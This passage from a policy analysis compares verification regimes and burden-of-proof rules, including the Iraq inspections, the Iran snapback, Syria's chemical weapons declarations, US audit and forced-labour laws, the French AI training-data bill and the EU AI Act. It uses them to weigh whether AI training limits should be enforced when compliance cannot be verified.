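The sanctions were largely a result of Resolution 687. They stayed in place because Iraq could not satisfy the Council, and they did severe harm for years after Iraq had destroyed its hidden stocks. Blix told the Council that Iraq could have avoided a decade of sanctions by cooperating in 1991. That is plausible, but cooperation in 1997 could not have supplied records that nobody had made. By then the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, had also rejected ending sanctions once Iraq met its weapons obligations. A state that expects sanctions to continue even if it complies has little reason to reveal embarrassing facts.

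The war is harder to blame on the rule. The Security Council had ordered inspections and reserved for itself the assessment of further breaches, and the inspectors were asking for months more to work. The United States and Britain went to war without a new Council decision, arguing that Iraq's breaches had revived a 1990 authorisation of force. They also publicly claimed that Iraq possessed forbidden weapons, so a rule that required a violation before any response would have protected Iraq only if someone independent had judged the evidence.

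That evidence was poor. Much of it came from American intelligence agencies, and the presidential commission found that their analysts had in effect "shifted the burden of proof" by requiring evidence that Iraq did not have the weapons. Some took contrary evidence as a further sign of concealment. When Iraq said that a batch of aluminium tubes was for rockets, analysts called this a cover story, although the tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets Iraq had declared in 1996. In twelve years, the agencies produced no analysis of the possibility that Saddam had destroyed his weapons to escape sanctions. A 2006 CIA review obtained by the National Security Archive (2012) also faulted analysts for not considering Iraq's behaviour from the Iraqi government's point of view.

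Suppose an analyst thinks there is an 80% chance that Iraq has hidden weapons, and that visits to 300 sites would have a 50% chance of missing them. If inspectors then find nothing, the analyst's estimate should fall to about 67%. But if the analyst assumes that Iraq can hide weapons perfectly, the estimate stays at 80% however many sites turn out to be empty, and inspections can't help an honest country show that it has no weapons.

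The rule contributed somewhat to the war because it produced figures that were easy to misuse. The day after Blix's January report, President Bush listed huge quantities of anthrax, botulinum toxin and nerve agents in his State of the Union address, and said Saddam had given no evidence of destroying them. UN inspectors had said roughly the same, but Bush's list sounded like an inventory of weapons Iraq still held. Most of the responsibility for the war still lies with the governments that treated a gap in Iraq's accounts as a stockpile, and some lies with Saddam, who for years preferred to keep his neighbours unsure whether he had such weapons.

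### The snapback

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Western governments wanted a way to restore UN sanctions that Russia or China could not veto, so Security Council resolution 2231 included a "snapback". Imposing sanctions ordinarily takes nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. Under the snapback, a single state in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed to be "significant non-performance", and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council adopted a resolution to keep them lifted. Supporters of sanctions relief would then need the nine votes, and any permanent member could veto the resolution.

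The notifying state's belief was enough to trigger the snapback, without an inspectorate finding a violation or reporting a failure to verify. This was a lower threshold than requiring either the finding or the report. The drafters relied on the fact that only a few governments could use it.

The United States was the first to try to restore the sanctions, in August 2020, although it had left the deal two years earlier. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members objected that it was no longer a participant, and most of the world ignored its announcement that the sanctions were back. The dispute exposed a weakness in the resolution, which did not specify who would decide whether a notice was valid.

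On 28 August 2025, France, Germany and Britain gave notice that they were starting the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran. The 2015 nuclear deal had capped enrichment at 3.67 per cent, and Iran had hundreds of kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. The three governments had offered to postpone the snapback for up to six months if Iran readmitted inspectors, dealt with the enriched stock and resumed talks with the United States. Iran took some steps in September, including signing an inspection agreement in Cairo, but the three governments considered them insufficient.

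On 19 September, four members (Russia, China, Pakistan and Algeria) voted for a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, nine voted against it, and two abstained. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to postpone the matter for six months failed by the same margin. The sanctions, which included an arms embargo, a ban on enrichment, and asset freezes, returned at the end of 27 September.

A deadline partly explains the timing. The power to use the snapback was due to expire on 18 October 2025. Because of the 30-day wait after a notice, the three governments had to act by mid-September or lose their strongest means of pressure, when diplomacy had barely resumed after the June bombing.

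Iran, Russia and China deny that the snapback was valid. They argue that the three European governments skipped the deal's procedure for disputes and broke the deal themselves, for instance by keeping sanctions that they should have lifted in 2023. Iran also presented its enrichment as a lawful response to the American withdrawal. The Europeans replied that they had invoked the disputes procedure in January 2020 and that resolution 2231 required only a notice. The Europeans have the better case on the text, since the resolution only encourages participants to use the disputes procedure first. The complaint about their own breaches is stronger as a matter of fairness, because the resolution let a government that had not met its own commitments punish another for the same failure.

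Russia and China, two of Iran's most important partners, said that they would not treat the restored sanctions as binding. The snapback had prevented them from vetoing the decision, but the sanctions still depended on governments to apply them. Iran's foreign minister said that the Cairo agreement could no longer serve as the basis for cooperation with inspectors, so the inspectors lost some of the access that the automatic penalty was meant to secure.

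### Challenge inspections that nobody requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member request a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that the inspected state cannot refuse. The Executive Council, made up of 41 member states, can stop a request only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours, so here too the inspection goes ahead by default.

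The inspected state must make "every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance". It may cover equipment or close off a room to protect secrets unrelated to the convention, but it must then offer the inspectors another way to resolve their concern. The state gets 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country. It then has up to 108 hours to let them into the site, so up to five days can pass between notice and access.

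As far as is publicly known, no state has requested such an inspection. The accuser has to name a place and explain its concern, which can reveal an intelligence source. Five days may be enough to clean a small laboratory, and if inspectors find nothing, the suspect looks innocent and the accuser reckless. The Executive Council may ask an accuser that abused the procedure to pay for the inspection. The target might also retaliate with a request of its own. The longer the procedure goes unused, the more hostile the first request will seem.

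States also have gentler options. After the Novichok poisoning in Salisbury in 2018, Britain accused Russia of running a secret chemical weapons programme, but asked the OPCW only to help identify the poison. In 2019 the United States said that Myanmar might still have an undeclared facility from the 1980s, and pursued this in talks. The right to demand an inspection may still deter some violations, though nobody can count how many. But a procedure that requires one government to accuse another in public is a poor way to resolve ordinary doubts.

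### Syria's declaration

Syria joined the convention in 2013, shortly after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to bomb. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and by early 2016 an international operation had destroyed them. In 2014 the OPCW set up a special team to examine the declaration. The team found traces of chemicals that Syria had not declared, and Syria's explanations kept changing. Syria amended its declaration many times. By late 2024 the team had raised 26 issues and resolved seven.

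For a decade the OPCW kept reporting that it could not regard Syria's declaration as accurate and complete. It was in effect reporting a failure to verify, but for a long time these reports had no consequences. The convention attaches no automatic penalty to such a finding. The Executive Council needs a two-thirds majority for important decisions, and Russia defended Syria there as it did in the Security Council.

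Evidence that Syria had used the weapons changed matters. In April 2020 a new OPCW investigation team reported reasonable grounds to believe that Syria's air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. In July the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities involved, declare any other chemical weapons it had, and resolve the open issues in its declaration. Syria did none of this. In April 2021 the convention's members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's right to vote and hold office in the organisation.

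Wasil and colleagues attribute the suspension to both the use of chemical weapons and Syria's failure to comply with inspections. That is formally correct, because the demands of July 2020 covered both. But Syria's declaration had been in doubt for six years before the Council set a deadline, which it did within three months of the report on Ltamenah.

The inspectors' doubts proved well founded. After the fall of Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, the new government let the OPCW visit sites that the old one had never declared. The OPCW said in 2025 that more than 100 further sites might have been connected to the chemical weapons programme.

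### What separates the cases

For years, inspectors reported that both Iraq and Syria had submitted incomplete declarations, that documents were missing, and that quantities did not add up. Iraq had no stockpile, while Syria had kept enough sarin to go on attacking people with it. Nobody could have told from the gaps alone which state still had weapons. Yet Iraq suffered long sanctions and an invasion, while Syria lost its voting rights at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The difference in penalty depended more on the states' allies and enemies than on the strength of the evidence, and in hindsight the harsher penalty went to the wrong state.

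Giving inspectors access did not save Iraq from invasion in 2003, because access could not replace the missing records. Blix contrasted Iraq with South Africa, which chose to give up its nuclear weapons and then worked with IAEA inspectors for two years. South Africa had also dismantled its bombs in secret, but it had kept operating records from its enrichment plant, which inspectors could use to check how much weapons material it had made. An AI developer that secretly deleted a forbidden model to comply with a new training limit would be in Iraq's position, with nothing left to show how many such models it had trained. Drafters can reduce this risk by requiring developers to keep records from the first day and to delete such models only under supervision.

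The snapback avoided the paralysis that protected Syria. The risk of a false alarm was relatively low because inspectors had measured Iran's enriched uranium before the war. The same mechanism would have been much more dangerous in a case like Iraq's, where the suspicion rested on what nobody could find. Automatic sanctions can also be hard to lift. Under resolution 687, one permanent member could keep Iraq's sanctions in place indefinitely, and the same has been true of Iran's since September 2025. Lifting Iran's sanctions takes a new resolution, which France, Britain or the United States can veto even if Iran accounts for all its enriched uranium.

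## Which laws already put the burden of showing absence on companies?

Two American laws restrict companies without proof of wrongdoing. The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act bans trading in a company's shares if US regulators have been unable to inspect its auditor for several years in a row. The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act bars imports linked to the Chinese region of Xinjiang unless the importer can show that they were made without forced labour. AI laws mostly do not go this far. A French bill on training data comes closest, but the National Assembly has not yet voted on it. The European Union can fine AI developers for withholding information, but not if they are genuinely unable to supply it.

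### Auditors out of reach

Companies listed in the United States publish audited accounts, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the auditors by reviewing their working papers for a sample of audits. For more than a decade, the Chinese authorities refused to let it review the audits of Chinese companies, according to the law firm Orrick (2022). In 2020 one of those companies, the café chain Luckin Coffee, admitted that employees had invented about $300 million of sales. Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act that December.

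Under the Act, the PCAOB decides whether it can completely inspect the audit firms in a given country. If a position taken by that country's authorities prevents this, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, lists the companies that rely on those firms. After three consecutive years on the list, a company's shares can no longer trade on US exchanges or over the counter, according to National Law Review's *PCAOB Confirms Complete Access to Inspect and Investigate Chinese Auditing Firms*. Congress shortened this period to two years at the end of 2022. Neither regulator has to suspect a problem with the accounts. A company with accurate books that it is willing to show could still lose its listing because Chinese law forbids its auditor to hand over the papers without the state's permission.

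On 16 December 2021 the PCAOB found that it could not inspect audit firms in mainland China or Hong Kong. Winston & Strawn's *PCAOB Resets the Clock on Delisting for China-Based Companies* notes that in each case a position taken by the local authorities prevented inspection. During 2022 the SEC identified more than 170 companies, including Alibaba, as using auditors the PCAOB could not inspect. China began to soften its stance in April, and on 26 August its authorities signed a Statement of Protocol with the PCAOB, allowing it to choose which firms and audits to inspect, see complete working papers and interview the staff.

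The PCAOB then tested the agreement before relying on it. From September to November, its inspectors examined the files of two firms in Hong Kong and concluded, according to the National Law Review, that the Chinese authorities "did not obstruct" them. On 15 December 2022 the PCAOB withdrew its finding, which reset the three-year clock to zero before any company had come close to the limit.

PCAOB's *Fact Sheet* (2022) credits the Act with giving it the leverage to secure access. The timing supports that, since a decade of talks had failed and China signed within nine months of the finding. The inspections were also useful, since the PCAOB reported in May 2023 that in seven of the eight audits it had examined, the auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinions. The accounts may still have been accurate, but nobody outside China could have discovered the missing evidence if the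 law had required proof of fraud first.

The conditions were unusually favourable, though, because China could end the problem by changing its policy, and the United States controlled access to stock markets where Chinese companies badly wanted to be listed. The Act also covers only obstruction by a government. If an audit firm let the PCAOB in but had lost its files in a flood, the Act would not apply, whereas paragraph 19 of the nuclear safeguards agreements could apply to a state in a similar position.

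Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. This is acceptable for a stock exchange, because American investors no longer depend on accounts that nobody can check. But a training limit would gain nothing if a developer left and kept training elsewhere.

### Goods from Xinjiang

The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, in force since June 2022, presumes that anything made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, or by a company on an official list, was made with forced labour. It responds to Chinese state programmes that place Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim minorities in work they are not free to refuse. China denies that the work is forced. American customs officers could already stop goods made with forced labour under a 1930 law, but they first needed information pointing to a particular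 product or producer. The Act removes that requirement for the goods it covers because independent investigators cannot work freely in Xinjiang.

An importer whose shipment Customs and Border Protection (CBP) detains has two ways to get it released. The importer can show that the Act does not apply, because no part of the goods came from Xinjiang or from a listed company. Or it can accept the connection and prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that nobody was forced to work. The second route also requires the importer to have answered all of CBP's questions, and CBP must report every exception to Congress.

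CBP is not publicly known to have granted such an exception. Several large audit firms stopped inspecting factories in Xinjiang in 2020 because workers who complained to a visitor might be punished. A factory that treated its workers well would therefore have no credible way to show it. The presumption for goods from Xinjiang is almost impossible to rebut in practice, although the law allows it.

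Importers usually try to prove that their goods have no link to Xinjiang, which means documenting the whole supply chain. Under its guidance, US Customs and Border Protection asks solar panel importers for orders, invoices and production records from the quartz mine through silicon metal, polysilicon, ingots, wafers and cells. The importers may never have dealt with the companies at the start of that chain. Importers of cotton goods have to trace the cotton back to the bale.

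Showing absence is much harder when a factory mixes materials from different sources. Suppose a factory buys 1,000 tonnes of polysilicon from Germany and 1,000 tonnes from Xinjiang. Even if its German invoices are genuine and cover more than enough material for the panels it ships to America, they do not show that the German material went into those panels. CBP warns importers that goods from such factories risk detention. A developer with good records for only part of a cluster's time faces the same difficulty.

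By the summer of 2025, CBP had stopped more than 16,000 shipments, worth about $3.7 billion, and refused entry to roughly 10,000 of them, according to its published statistics. Electronics, largely solar equipment, made up much of the value, and importers often got these shipments released once they had traced the polysilicon. These figures don't show how many refusals were false alarms. An importer may have lacked one invoice from a supplier's supplier, or may have decided that the paperwork would cost more than the goods, since the average shipment was worth only about $220,000.

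Even a mistaken refusal has limited effects, because the importer loses a sale or ships the goods to another country and the rest of its business continues. The Act has also changed how companies keep records. Some solar manufacturers set up separate supply chains for the American market, with records showing that the polysilicon came from outside Xinjiang. They could still use Xinjiang polysilicon for customers elsewhere, so better documentation in America does not necessarily mean less forced labour in China.

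### The French bill on training data

Authors who suspect that a company trained an AI model on their books have trouble proving it because the company holds the evidence. Sénat's *Proposition de loi relative à l'instauration d'une présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels* (2026), a French bill introduced by Senator Laure Darcos and colleagues, would shift part of the burden of proof to the company. Under the text that the Senate adopted on 8 April 2026, a court in a civil dispute would presume that an AI provider had used a protected work once a sign made that use plausible. The sign could concern how the company developed or deployed the system, or what the system produced. The provider could rebut the presumption by proving that it had not used the work.

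Such signs include a model reproducing passages from a book or generating pictures in an artist's style, according to the Sénat's summary of the bill, *Présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels par les fournisseurs d'IA* (2026). Maurel's report for the National Assembly's culture committee, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires culturelles* (2026), adds proof that a developer downloaded books from a pirate library. The Conseil d'État, which advises parliament on draft laws, says in *Avis sur une proposition de loi* (2026) that a single sign can be enough, and that it may come from documents disclosed in a foreign lawsuit.

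The bill presumes that a company used a work, but not that the use was illegal. EU law allows anyone to copy works for data analysis if they have lawful access and the owner has not opted out, and developers rely on this exception. A company could therefore fail to disprove use and still win the case. Similarly, a failure to verify compliance with a training limit does not establish guilt.

Developers object that they cannot prove a negative. Alexandre Rudoni, a lawyer writing in Journal du Net's *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026), calls it impossible to establish that a particular work was not used "among billions of parameters". Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée* reports that Arthur Mensch, who heads the French developer Mistral, argues that proving non-use across billions of words would force a company to expose its industrial secrets. He would prefer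 a levy on the revenue of all AI providers operating in Europe to finance a fund for creative work.

The senators reply that this is hard to accept from companies whose core business is processing data on a massive scale. Maurel argues that whoever develops a technology is responsible for knowing what went into it, and expects the bill to make developers document their sources and buy licences before anyone sues. For trade secrets, the Conseil d'État points to a court-appointed expert bound by confidentiality rules.

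Rudoni's version of the objection is misplaced because a novel's absence can be checked by searching the training data rather than the model's parameters. Searching stored text for a known passage is routine. It is harder with paraphrased text or altered images, and impossible if the developer has discarded the data. The Conseil d'État notes that a company that builds products on a model trained by someone else could bring the model's developer into the lawsuit and might escape liability altogether.

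The senators' reply also has a gap. A search that finds nothing only helps if the developer has handed over everything it trained on, and skill at processing data does not establish that. The court's expert would have to check that the dataset was complete, perhaps by comparing its size with the training records. Good records can reduce this problem, so "impossible" is too strong a word for companies that start keeping them now.

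Rudoni also asks why France needs a presumption when an author can already request an expert, who could settle the matter. Experts sometimes find nothing conclusive, and under the presumption the company, rather than the author, would then lose for lack of data. French judges may already draw conclusions from a party's refusal to cooperate with an expert, so the bill would matter most where the company cooperates and the evidence still falls short.

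The Senate's text seems unfair in applying to cases already before the courts. A developer that deleted its data years ago for ordinary reasons would, like Iraq, lack the records to defend itself. A court could reduce this unfairness by asking for stronger signs of use in older cases.

The other main dispute is how strong a sign should be. Rudoni fears that resemblance alone would trigger the presumption almost every time, since works in the same genre tend to resemble each other. Bouhadjera (2026) recounts in *IA et droit d'auteur* that Prisca Thevenot, a member of the Assembly from the president's party, proposed requiring several serious and consistent signs. The committee rejected her proposal after Maurel, its rapporteur, objected that it would make proof too hard again.

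In a resolution of March 2026, which Maurel quotes, the European Parliament suggested a different trigger: a rebuttable presumption of use where an AI provider had not been fully transparent about its data. This is closer to a verification trigger than the one in the French text, because the failure to disclose would itself set it off. It also seems fairer to developers, who could avoid the presumption by disclosing but cannot prevent a chance resemblance between two songs. However, the resolution is not binding, and Mensch wants to avoid full disclosure.

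The bill has wide support but has not passed the Assembly. The Senate passed it unanimously, and the Assembly's committee approved it on 2 June by 29 votes to 8, according to CNews' *IA générative* (2026). The full Assembly did not reach it on 11 June or on 19 November, when the sitting ended at midnight. Members had tabled 110 amendments to its one article, which supporters called obstruction. *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos* (Burnod, 2026) reports that the committee adopted a compromise amendment on 18 November. Journal du Net mentions 4 February 2027 as a possible date for the Assembly to try again, but Bouhadjera found no new date in the official file on 20 November. If the Assembly changes the text, the bill must go back to the Senate, with little time left before the 2027 presidential election.

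### What the EU can demand from developers

Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model, meaning one that can perform a wide range of tasks, has capabilities serious enough to pose a "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer of such a model has extra duties, such as testing it and reporting serious incidents. Under Article 52 the developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission rejects the argument if the developer has not substantiated it. The developer may train and sell the model either way, so losing the argument is a much smaller burden than a halt would be.

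Articles 91 to 93 let the Commission check compliance. Under Article 91, it can request a model's technical documentation and any other information it needs. If that information is insufficient, the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, can evaluate the model under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so. The Office can demand access through the model's ordinary interface or other technical means, including the source code. It can therefore inspect a model more closely when the information is inconclusive, without first establishing a breach.

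Article 93 allows the Commission to require a developer to comply with its duties, or to reduce a risk if the evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission can also restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn from the market where this is "necessary and appropriate". That power does not expressly depend on a proven breach, but a court would probably expect much more than an incomplete file before it accepted a withdrawal as proportionate.

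Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that ignores a request for information, gives incomplete or misleading answers, or denies access for an evaluation. It does not have to show that the model is dangerous or that the developer broke any other rule. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

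The ceiling is the same for breaking the Act's substantive rules, so a company can't lower its maximum fine by obstructing an investigation to hide a violation. EU competition law caps fines at 1 per cent of turnover for obstructing an inspection, compared with 10 per cent for running a cartel. Fines for obstruction can still be large. In 2006 Commission inspectors sealed a room at the energy company E.ON overnight and found the seal damaged in the morning. E.ON suggested cleaning fluid and vibrations as possible causes. The Commission fined it €38 million without showing that anyone had removed a document, and the EU's courts upheld the fine.

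Article 101 applies only to developers that act intentionally or negligently. A developer that gives the AI Office full access has not committed an offence if its honest records still fail to settle a question. Careless record-keeping might count as negligence, particularly if the Act required the records, but an unforeseeable server failure presumably would not. The Act therefore penalises developers that refuse to cooperate, but provides for more inspection when a cooperative developer's evidence is inconclusive.

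The Commission has been able to use these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. No fines under Article 101 are publicly known from the first four months. The Commission does not have to announce requests for information, so the lack of public cases is weak evidence of inactivity. Fines would also take time, because a developer is entitled to see the Commission's preliminary findings and answer them. Under the EU's rules for online platforms, the Commission took two years after opening its case against X to fine the company €120 million, in December 2025, partly for denying researchers access to data.

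### State laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including failing to publish or making a false statement about catastrophic risks. The law does not require an outside audit, but a developer must disclose how far it used outside evaluators, even if it used none.

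New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the state's financial regulator, and penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. It doesn't require an outside audit either, so neither state attaches a consequence to failing one.

Illinois's SB 315 requires outside audits. A state can enforce this kind of requirement against a developer that refuses to be audited. It is less useful when the auditor gets full access and reports that it could not confirm the developer's claims. The developer has then met the requirement, and it can continue training unless the law attaches a consequence to the auditor's conclusion. The PCAOB's 2021 finding had force because Congress had already written such a consequence into the Act.

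The White House accord of 29 September 2026 also provides for audits but does not legally require them. President Trump signed it with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It describes four layers of control: a company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an independent outsider checks it again, and a board committee oversees the results. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, the accord sets no penalties and names no agency to supervise compliance. It does not specify who counts as independent or what auditors must test, and companies need not publish the reports.

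Refusing or failing an audit therefore has no legal consequence under the accord. The board committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes any problems, but the accord does not specify what the committee must do after a bad report. Telling customers that a model had passed an audit it had failed could still count as a deceptive practice under US consumer law. A company that said nothing about the audit would run much less legal risk.

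In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States compares the accord with the agreements the committee negotiates with companies. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. In the accord, the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. The official says any government lawyer would strike out both words. The word "will" appears only in the companies' promise to meet regularly to develop standards.

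## Why act without proof of a violation, and why not?

The European Union can fine an AI developer that withholds its records, but not a careful one whose honest records fail to show whether it complied. A training limit with a verification trigger, which allows action when compliance can't be verified, would apply to both. The case for such a trigger is that the developer holds the evidence, that proof may arrive only after someone has trained and copied the forbidden model, and that waiting for proof rewards obstruction. The case against is that compliant developers will suffer, rivals will exploit any doubt, inspections leak secrets, and states and companies that expect false alarms will refuse to take part. The arguments in favour are strong when a developer refuses inspection, but when it cooperates and still can't show that it complied, they depend largely on whether inspectors can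 tell a real accident from a staged one.

### The developer holds the evidence

Hardly anyone disputes that the developer knows what its chips did and the inspectors don't. To justify a verification trigger, supporters must also argue that it is fair for whoever can preserve the evidence most cheaply to lose when it is missing. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) estimate that storing the data that passes through a large model adds only about 0.01 per cent to the cost of processing it. Inspectors would spend far more reconstructing nine missing days from electricity records and interviews, and might still fail.

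A defender of the violation trigger can reply that inspectors do not depend on the developer alone. Whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence services, three of the six methods that Baker and colleagues describe, rely on people. A large secret run needs researchers, managers and data-centre staff, and any of them might talk. But the paper rates the effectiveness of all three methods as unclear, because it depends on how loyal those people are and how well they lie. Anyone who waits for proof from these sources is therefore relying on a leak that may never come.

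The premise about fairness is easier to dispute. It justifies blaming a developer for missing records that it could have kept, but not for ones it had no reason to keep, such as logs from before the limit existed.

### Proof may come too late

Mark Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, warns that a regime provides information rather than a warning if it detects a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model. The hidden 40-billion-parameter model in the invented case would be easy to copy, because at two bytes per parameter it would take up about 80 gigabytes and fit on a memory stick. Inspectors who proved the violation in June could punish the developer, but they could never be sure of finding every copy.

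Inspectors enforcing AI limits may have less time to act than nuclear inspectors have usually had. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Miles Brundage notes that the 2015 nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from a weapon. He thinks the equivalent period for some important changes in AI could be hours or even seconds, though he does not treat this as settled.

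Yet a verification trigger does not by itself speed up enforcement. In the hypothetical case, inspectors asked in May about gaps in March. By then a forbidden model would have existed for about six weeks, and a halt to new training would not remove it. More frequent checks would allow faster action, but according to Baker and colleagues, their cost rises roughly in proportion to their frequency. To catch a six-day run before it finished, inspectors would need reports every two or three days.

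The choice of trigger does matter in the period between the first doubt and the proof. If inspectors notice on 12 March that the logs have stopped, a verification trigger lets them order a pause the next day. Under a violation trigger, the cluster keeps running while they investigate. Baker and colleagues include a precautionary pause among their options for extreme cases. It would assure inspectors that no forbidden run was continuing on the declared chips, but it would not stop runs on hidden ones. Timing is therefore a better reason for a quick, reversible pause than for a penalty months later.

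### When refusing inspection pays

Suppose a developer has broken the limit and inspectors ask to come in. If it cooperates, they find the violation with probability p (here the chance of getting caught, not the chance that a run took place), and the developer pays a penalty F. If it refuses, it pays R and the inspectors learn nothing. A violator that cares only about its expected costs refuses whenever

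R < pF

If penalties require proof of a violation, refusing to cooperate carries no penalty, so every violator with some chance of getting caught should refuse. A modest fine for refusal barely helps. If the fine for a violation is $1 billion and cooperation has a 60 per cent chance of exposing it, refusal remains cheaper until the fine for refusing reaches $600 million. The EU's maximum fine for obstructing a cartel investigation is a tenth of the maximum for the cartel itself. A cartel member facing both maximum fines would therefore gain by obstructing if cooperation had a more than 10 per cent chance of exposing it, provided that obstruction kept the cartel secret.

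A violation often would not stay hidden after a refusal. If a whistleblower or an intelligence service would expose it anyway with probability q, the violator refuses only when the penalty for refusal, R, is less than (p − q)F. With q at 0.2, R needs to reach only $400 million, so good informants reduce the refusal penalty the treaty needs.

Baker and colleagues mention two ways to penalise refusal to cooperate. A treaty could presume that a party which refuses has broken the limit, or it could make refusal an offence in its own right. Either rule would penalise a developer that refuses access, but not one that grants access and still fails to show that it complied. The inequality therefore justifies a penalty for refusal, which drafters can add alongside one triggered by a violation.

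A violator can delete its logs, let inspectors in and blame a failed storage server. Because this looks like cooperation, a rule that penalizes only refusal would not cover it, and the harsher the penalty for open refusal, the more attractive a staged accident becomes. A verification trigger removes that advantage by attaching the same consequence to missing evidence whatever the cause. This seems to be the best argument for acting when a cooperative party cannot show that it complied, but the same consequence would also fall on honest developers whose servers did fail.

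A similar trick is to spread one serious violation over many small ambiguities. On the invented cluster, six unexplained days scattered over the spring would supply 720,000 chip-hours, slightly more than a run at the limit needs, and inspectors might excuse each day on its own. Baker and colleagues suggest deterring this by imposing part of the penalty for ambiguous findings, or the whole penalty with some probability.

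The main difficulty with the inequality is that compliant parties also obstruct inspections. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, conclude that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it feared the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam, not because it had weapons to hide. Let S be what a party loses when inspectors see its secrets. A compliant party refuses inspection when R < S, and a violator refuses when R < pF + S.

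Suppose S is $200 million and the other numbers stay the same. If refusal costs $100 million, both kinds of party refuse, and inspectors learn nothing from a refusal. At $500 million only the violator refuses, so refusal becomes strong evidence of guilt. Above $800 million nobody refuses, and inspectors find six in ten violations. But S varies from party to party, and inspectors cannot observe it. A government with intelligence work in the same building might value its secrets at many billions, so it would refuse at all of these prices and look guilty each time.

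### What a halt costs a compliant developer

Even when no secrets are at stake, a verification trigger will sometimes stop a developer that did nothing wrong. Switching off the invented cluster of 5,000 chips for 30 days would waste about $7.2 million of chip time at $2 per chip-hour, a rental price that Baker and colleagues use in one of their estimates. A cluster of 100,000 chips would waste $144 million, not counting the business lost when customers leave.

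Supporters can answer that the harm depends more on the response than on the trigger. In Baker and colleagues' paper, the mildest responses to ambiguous evidence are a request for clarification and a closer investigation of the suspicious site. A closer investigation takes time and money, but it either turns up clearer evidence or removes some of the suspicion. Developers could also protect themselves by keeping duplicate logs, and a verification trigger would give them a good reason to do so. This answer does not work for a developer that has no way to produce the evidence, since a penalty cannot make it do so.

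Formal theory does not help much with this objection. In Coe and Vaynman's model, monitors may miss a violation, but a state that complies always appears to comply. The model therefore leaves out false alarms. These matter for deterrence as well as fairness, because a party that expects to be punished whether or not it complies has less reason to keep the limit.

### What inspectors learn besides compliance

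Coe and Vaynman regard the exposure of secrets as the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, monitoring detects secret arming with probability τ. If τ is below some minimum, the monitored state will cheat. But monitoring also reveals that state's military weaknesses, and if τ is above some maximum, the other side gains more by exploiting them than by keeping the deal. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no amount of inspection makes a deal possible. The minimum rises with the speed and impact of cheating, so a deal to limit training is harder to reach if a forbidden run takes a few days and the resulting model matters a great deal.

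Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit the construction of large warships, which they could count through espionage, but they did not limit armies or air forces. Broader limits would have required inspections, which Britain resisted for fear of revealing weaknesses in its forces.

Daley points out that the same chips in a training cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A monitor checking only whether a run stayed below the limit could also learn how quickly a state can mobilise its chips, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work.

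AI Frontiers, which proposes placing inspectors inside laboratories, argues that rival states can already steal most of what inspectors would see. Employees change jobs, publish research and post breakthroughs on the company's internal chat, and spies can bribe insiders or break into networks. If so, inspections would add little to the risk of leaks. This argument is fairly convincing for research ideas but much less so for classified work, which governments protect more carefully and would be reluctant to put on the same servers as an inspected project.

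Technical safeguards could also limit what inspectors see. In the most restrictive version that Baker and colleagues discuss, a test would output only whether the developer complied, yes or no. That is enough if the answer is a clear yes, but if it is unclear, inspectors need to know more. The paper's more intrusive steps go as far as letting them read the developer's code. A verification trigger would then force an honest developer to choose between halting and disclosing what the safeguards were supposed to protect.

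### Daley's loop

Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, argued in August 2026 that secrecy and doubt feed each other. He considers an agreement between the United States and China under which each side would have to declare any training run above a certain size and let the other monitor it. The trouble develops as follows:

1. Each side fears that monitoring will double as spying, so it limits access.
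2. Limited access leaves doubt about whether the other side is complying.
3. Domestic opponents use the doubt to demand a higher standard of verification.
4. A higher standard requires more intrusive access, which increases the fear of spying.

Better technology can make this worse, because an AI system that detects a forbidden run from data on power use and network traffic may also infer a laboratory's research schedule from the same data. States would also have to worry about what a rival could learn by using future AI systems to analyze records it had stored years earlier.

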